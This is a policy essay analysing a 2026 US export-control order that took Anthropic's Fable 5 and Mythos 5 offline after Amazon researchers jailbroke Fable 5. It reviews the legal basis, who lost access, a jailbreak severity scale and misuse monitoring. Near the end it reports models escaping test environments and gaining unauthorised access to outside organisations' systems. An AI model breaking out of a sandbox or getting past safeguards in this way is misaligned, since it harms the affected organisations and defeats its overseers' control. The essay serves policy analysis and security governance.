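The government knew the release was coming. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and received no objection.

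Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

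Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had an obvious reason not to exaggerate. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nobody has named them, so it is unclear whether they had their own evidence or whether any competed with Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model.

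On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unexplained "national security threat". A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Accounts of the conversations differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Perhaps Anthropic was willing to work on the jailbreak but not to take the models down while it did so.

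### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly, usually to control sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Officials can issue them quickly because they do not have to publish a rule first. This one was far broader than usual, requiring a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026).

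If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, even in conversation, American law can treat the release as an export to that person's home country. The reasoning is that the person could take the knowledge home. The rule does not cover U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

The disputed question is whether someone who types a request to an AI model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that saying so is a considerable stretch, because the user sees an answer but never the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 holding that remote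 use of cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

The department's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. Distillation also threatens every strong American model, so it doesn't explain why the letter covered only two.

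Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities give the fear of military intelligence use a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide, so the legal theory remains largely untested.

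Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to tell them from foreigners. If 40 million of a model's users were foreign and a nationality check caught 99.9% of them, 40,000 would still have access, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Many of Anthropic's engineers were also foreign. The company might have built a workable check in a few months, but the order took effect immediately.

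Barring foreigners from using the models was also a strange response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same technique. The ban makes more sense as a way to force Anthropic to withdraw the models, which officials had asked it to do without success.

### The case for speed

The government's case is that wrongly shutting down a model is easier to reverse than wrongly leaving it running. A company can restore a model that runs on its own servers within days, but nobody can undo the theft if an attacker uses the model to break into a bank. Several companies apparently knew about the problem, so criminals might soon have found it too. An administration official told Axios that no other model exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that the government needed time to harden its own systems before anyone released such a model.

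Officials also trusted Anthropic less than they had in April. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

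Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had also used the jailbreak. If they were right, the case for acting within hours would be much stronger. But Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion.

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not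 already get elsewhere.

The company ran these tests itself, but the other models are public, so Amazon and the government could easily repeat them. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in the report. She thought the model had given the kind of help defenders need.

However, even a harmless result can reveal a weakness and give reason to look for others. According to a staff member's post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would get a model to help with a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic said that nobody had found one by the end of June, but that it expected somebody eventually would.

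The jailbreak of Fable 5 could justify a short pause for that model, but it is a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The partners using Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak gave them nothing new. The government could have asked Anthropic to keep Fable 5 running and send every request about computer security to an older model. If any evidence of weak safeguards is enough for a shutdown, other companies' models should have gone offline too.

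FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, compared four leading models in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5 by then, so the result does not show how the model would have performed in early June. An official could also reply that a broken safeguard matters less on a weaker model, but that reply again raises Anthropic's question of what the jailbreak enabled people to do.

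### Who lost access

Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday in June that they would lose Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta. One of his sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements. Although the order was meant to protect American security, the NSA's red teams, which test the security of American networks, also lost access, according to a US official whom an Economist editor cited. The official said this happened because their permission came through Glasswing.

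Companies defending their own systems lost Mythos too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who said the restriction further reduced the shrinking time left to prepare before attackers catch up. She also pointed out that security teams employ many foreigners, so even a ban that spared Americans would have split those teams. The damage is hard to quantify because an 18-day delay matters a great deal if an attacker finds a flaw during that time, but little if nobody else finds it.

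Allies lost access along with adversaries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about relying on other countries' technology. Some supporters of export controls also criticized the order. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called it "not well thought-out" because it even barred Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from their research, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

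The order may also have made AI companies less willing to report problems with their own models. A company that tells officials about a jailbreak now has to consider that they might shut down its product the next day. Its competitors have a reason to report jailbreaks in its models, since doing so could take a rival's best model off the market. A future government will need companies to report their own problems more than this one did, because the models will be more dangerous.

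### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress". He allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

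The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This was reasonable because the government could vet a short list of users much more easily than it could vet the public. But if officials trusted these organisations on 26 June, they probably gained little by cutting them off two weeks earlier.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this without issuing an export-control letter. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

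The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. Anthropic made four commitments:

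- It will give government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
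- It will work with officials and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The first commitment would not have prevented the June dispute, because officials had already tested Fable 5 before its release. The second might have helped, since officials would have received Anthropic's assessment of the jailbreak along with news of it. Anthropic also said such rules should become law and apply equally to every frontier developer. It has supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

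Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the department's own experts may have seen less reason for a shutdown than its secretary did.

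Anthropic has since added another layer of monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, the method would flag about 78 of them along with about 10,000 innocent ones, so it can only be a first filter. Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. That supports Anthropic's claim that monitoring can make up for imperfect safeguards, but it also means that some users were getting past the earlier layers.

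### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, nobody had an agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find or obtain it. The total gives a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to the tools the attacker already has, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

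On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would get CJS-0, because every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. That score favors Anthropic, so an official might want somebody else to do the scoring. But the first question is the right one to ask, since uplift studies try to answer the same question.

Because the scale compares jailbreaks with existing tools, a jailbreak's rating can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it now would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. That seems right for a flaw that people have had years to repair. The comparison is more troubling if one careless company releases a model that can build dangerous new exploits. The same help from every other model then immediately looks less serious,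 although the victims are no safer. The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the danger, so a government also needs some measure of the total danger.

The draft also does not specify what officials should do at each level. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but a scale cannot prevent another sudden shutdown unless the government ties its response to the score. By December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have published a final version, and there was no public sign that any government had adopted one.

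Anthropic also opened a programme through which anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme more transparent than usual. However, the programme pays nothing for reports and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

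### The secret framework of August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

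Officials have a good reason to hide the hacking tests, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. The public could safely know how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and whether a company can appeal.

Some details of the framework came out anyway. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that it excludes models that anyone can download, and encourages companies to share their other models as close to public release as possible. The exclusion should seem odd to a planner who worries about the worst case, because testing before release is most valuable for models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. The framework couldn't compel Chinese developers to take part, but it could have included an invitation to American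 developers of downloadable models.

The meeting came soon after a series of accidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. No outside attacker had jailbroken these models, so better safeguards against hostile users would not necessarily have helped. A review shortly before release may also come too late, because models can be dangerous while the company is still testing them.

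Lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, as Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Senate Democrats called it "unfocused" and claimed that the confusion was driving American companies to Chinese models (Gioino, 2026). Those models are also cheaper, which may explain more of the shift.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, who could restore access, and by what criteria. A company needs answers to these basic questions before it can know how to comply.

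The administration could fairly defend its first few days by saying that nobody had faced such a case before and that writing a rule takes months. That defence is less convincing by August, when officials had finished a framework but still would not publish it. They also had not settled which agency should test the models. CAISI had the technical staff and agreements with the companies, but the White House told it to delete an announcement, step back and stop communicating with the public, according to KEYT. Some officials wanted the NSA to run the tests.

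### A proposed centre for AI threat warnings

Rebecca Hersman thinks the government and the companies handled the events of June badly because they had no shared facts. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went along. She proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where the government and the companies would pool what they know about people trying to misuse AI.

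An AI company can see what its users ask for but may not know that one of them works for a weapons programme, while an intelligence agency may know about the programme but not which model its scientists use. The clearinghouse in the June order would not bring this information together, because it deals with software flaws.

Hersman is more worried about biology than about hacking. Companies and agencies already exchange warnings about cyberattacks, which are common and leave records. Biological attacks are rare, the most useful intelligence about them is highly classified, and no established channel exists for sharing it with AI companies. She expects models to reach dangerous levels of biological ability faster than institutions can adapt.

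A centre might have helped in June. If its staff had received Amazon's report, they could have run the same test on other public models and told Bessent within a day or two whether Fable 5 added anything to what those models could do. But companies would have to trust the centre with their worst findings, and the Commerce Department had just used one such finding to close a product. Companies would probably want a guarantee that officials could not act on a warning until the centre's technical staff had checked it, unless an attack was already under way. The government would have to give secrets to companies that employ many foreigners, so it might share only vague warnings.

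### The Pentagon's view of companies' duty

On 4 June, eight days before the order, Pentagon official Emil Michael said AI companies had "a responsibility" to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He credited "even Anthropic" with agreeing to let the government examine such models for 30 days. Yet he had earlier called Anthropic a supply chain risk after it insisted on two limits to the Pentagon's own use of Claude.

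Michael's positions can be reconciled on the view that an AI company should guard against outsiders while the law governs the Pentagon. Similarly, a company that makes explosives has to lock its warehouse against thieves, but it does not tell the army where to use the explosives. Congress, the courts and voters can restrain the armed forces but have little power over a foreign spy or an anonymous hacker.

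The administration accepts some limits that it writes itself, such as the ban on unlawful surveillance in its June memorandum, but suppliers cannot add to them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the administration's earlier AI directives had avoided such restrictions.

But the division is hard to maintain inside a model, because training it to refuse hackers can also make it refuse soldiers. The D.C. Circuit cited such training when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September, so a company that takes Michael's advice seriously could give the Pentagon a reason to exclude it. Separate versions for vetted users, such as Mythos 5, reduce this conflict, but a disloyal employee or a spy with a stolen password could do more harm with a version that has few safeguards.

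Michael also relies on the companies' engineers to recognise when a model is dangerous in a hacker's hands, but dismisses their judgement about what limits to set when an officer wants to use it in a weapon.

Michael's positions are therefore consistent about who has authority, but not about how to plan for the worst case. The administration treated a narrow jailbreak as an emergency because of what somebody might do with it. When Anthropic raised the possibility of officials using AI to profile Americans, the Pentagon replied that it did not want to do so and that the law was sufficient. A planner who judged both dangers by what somebody might do would want a safeguard against profiling that did not depend on the intentions of the people in office.
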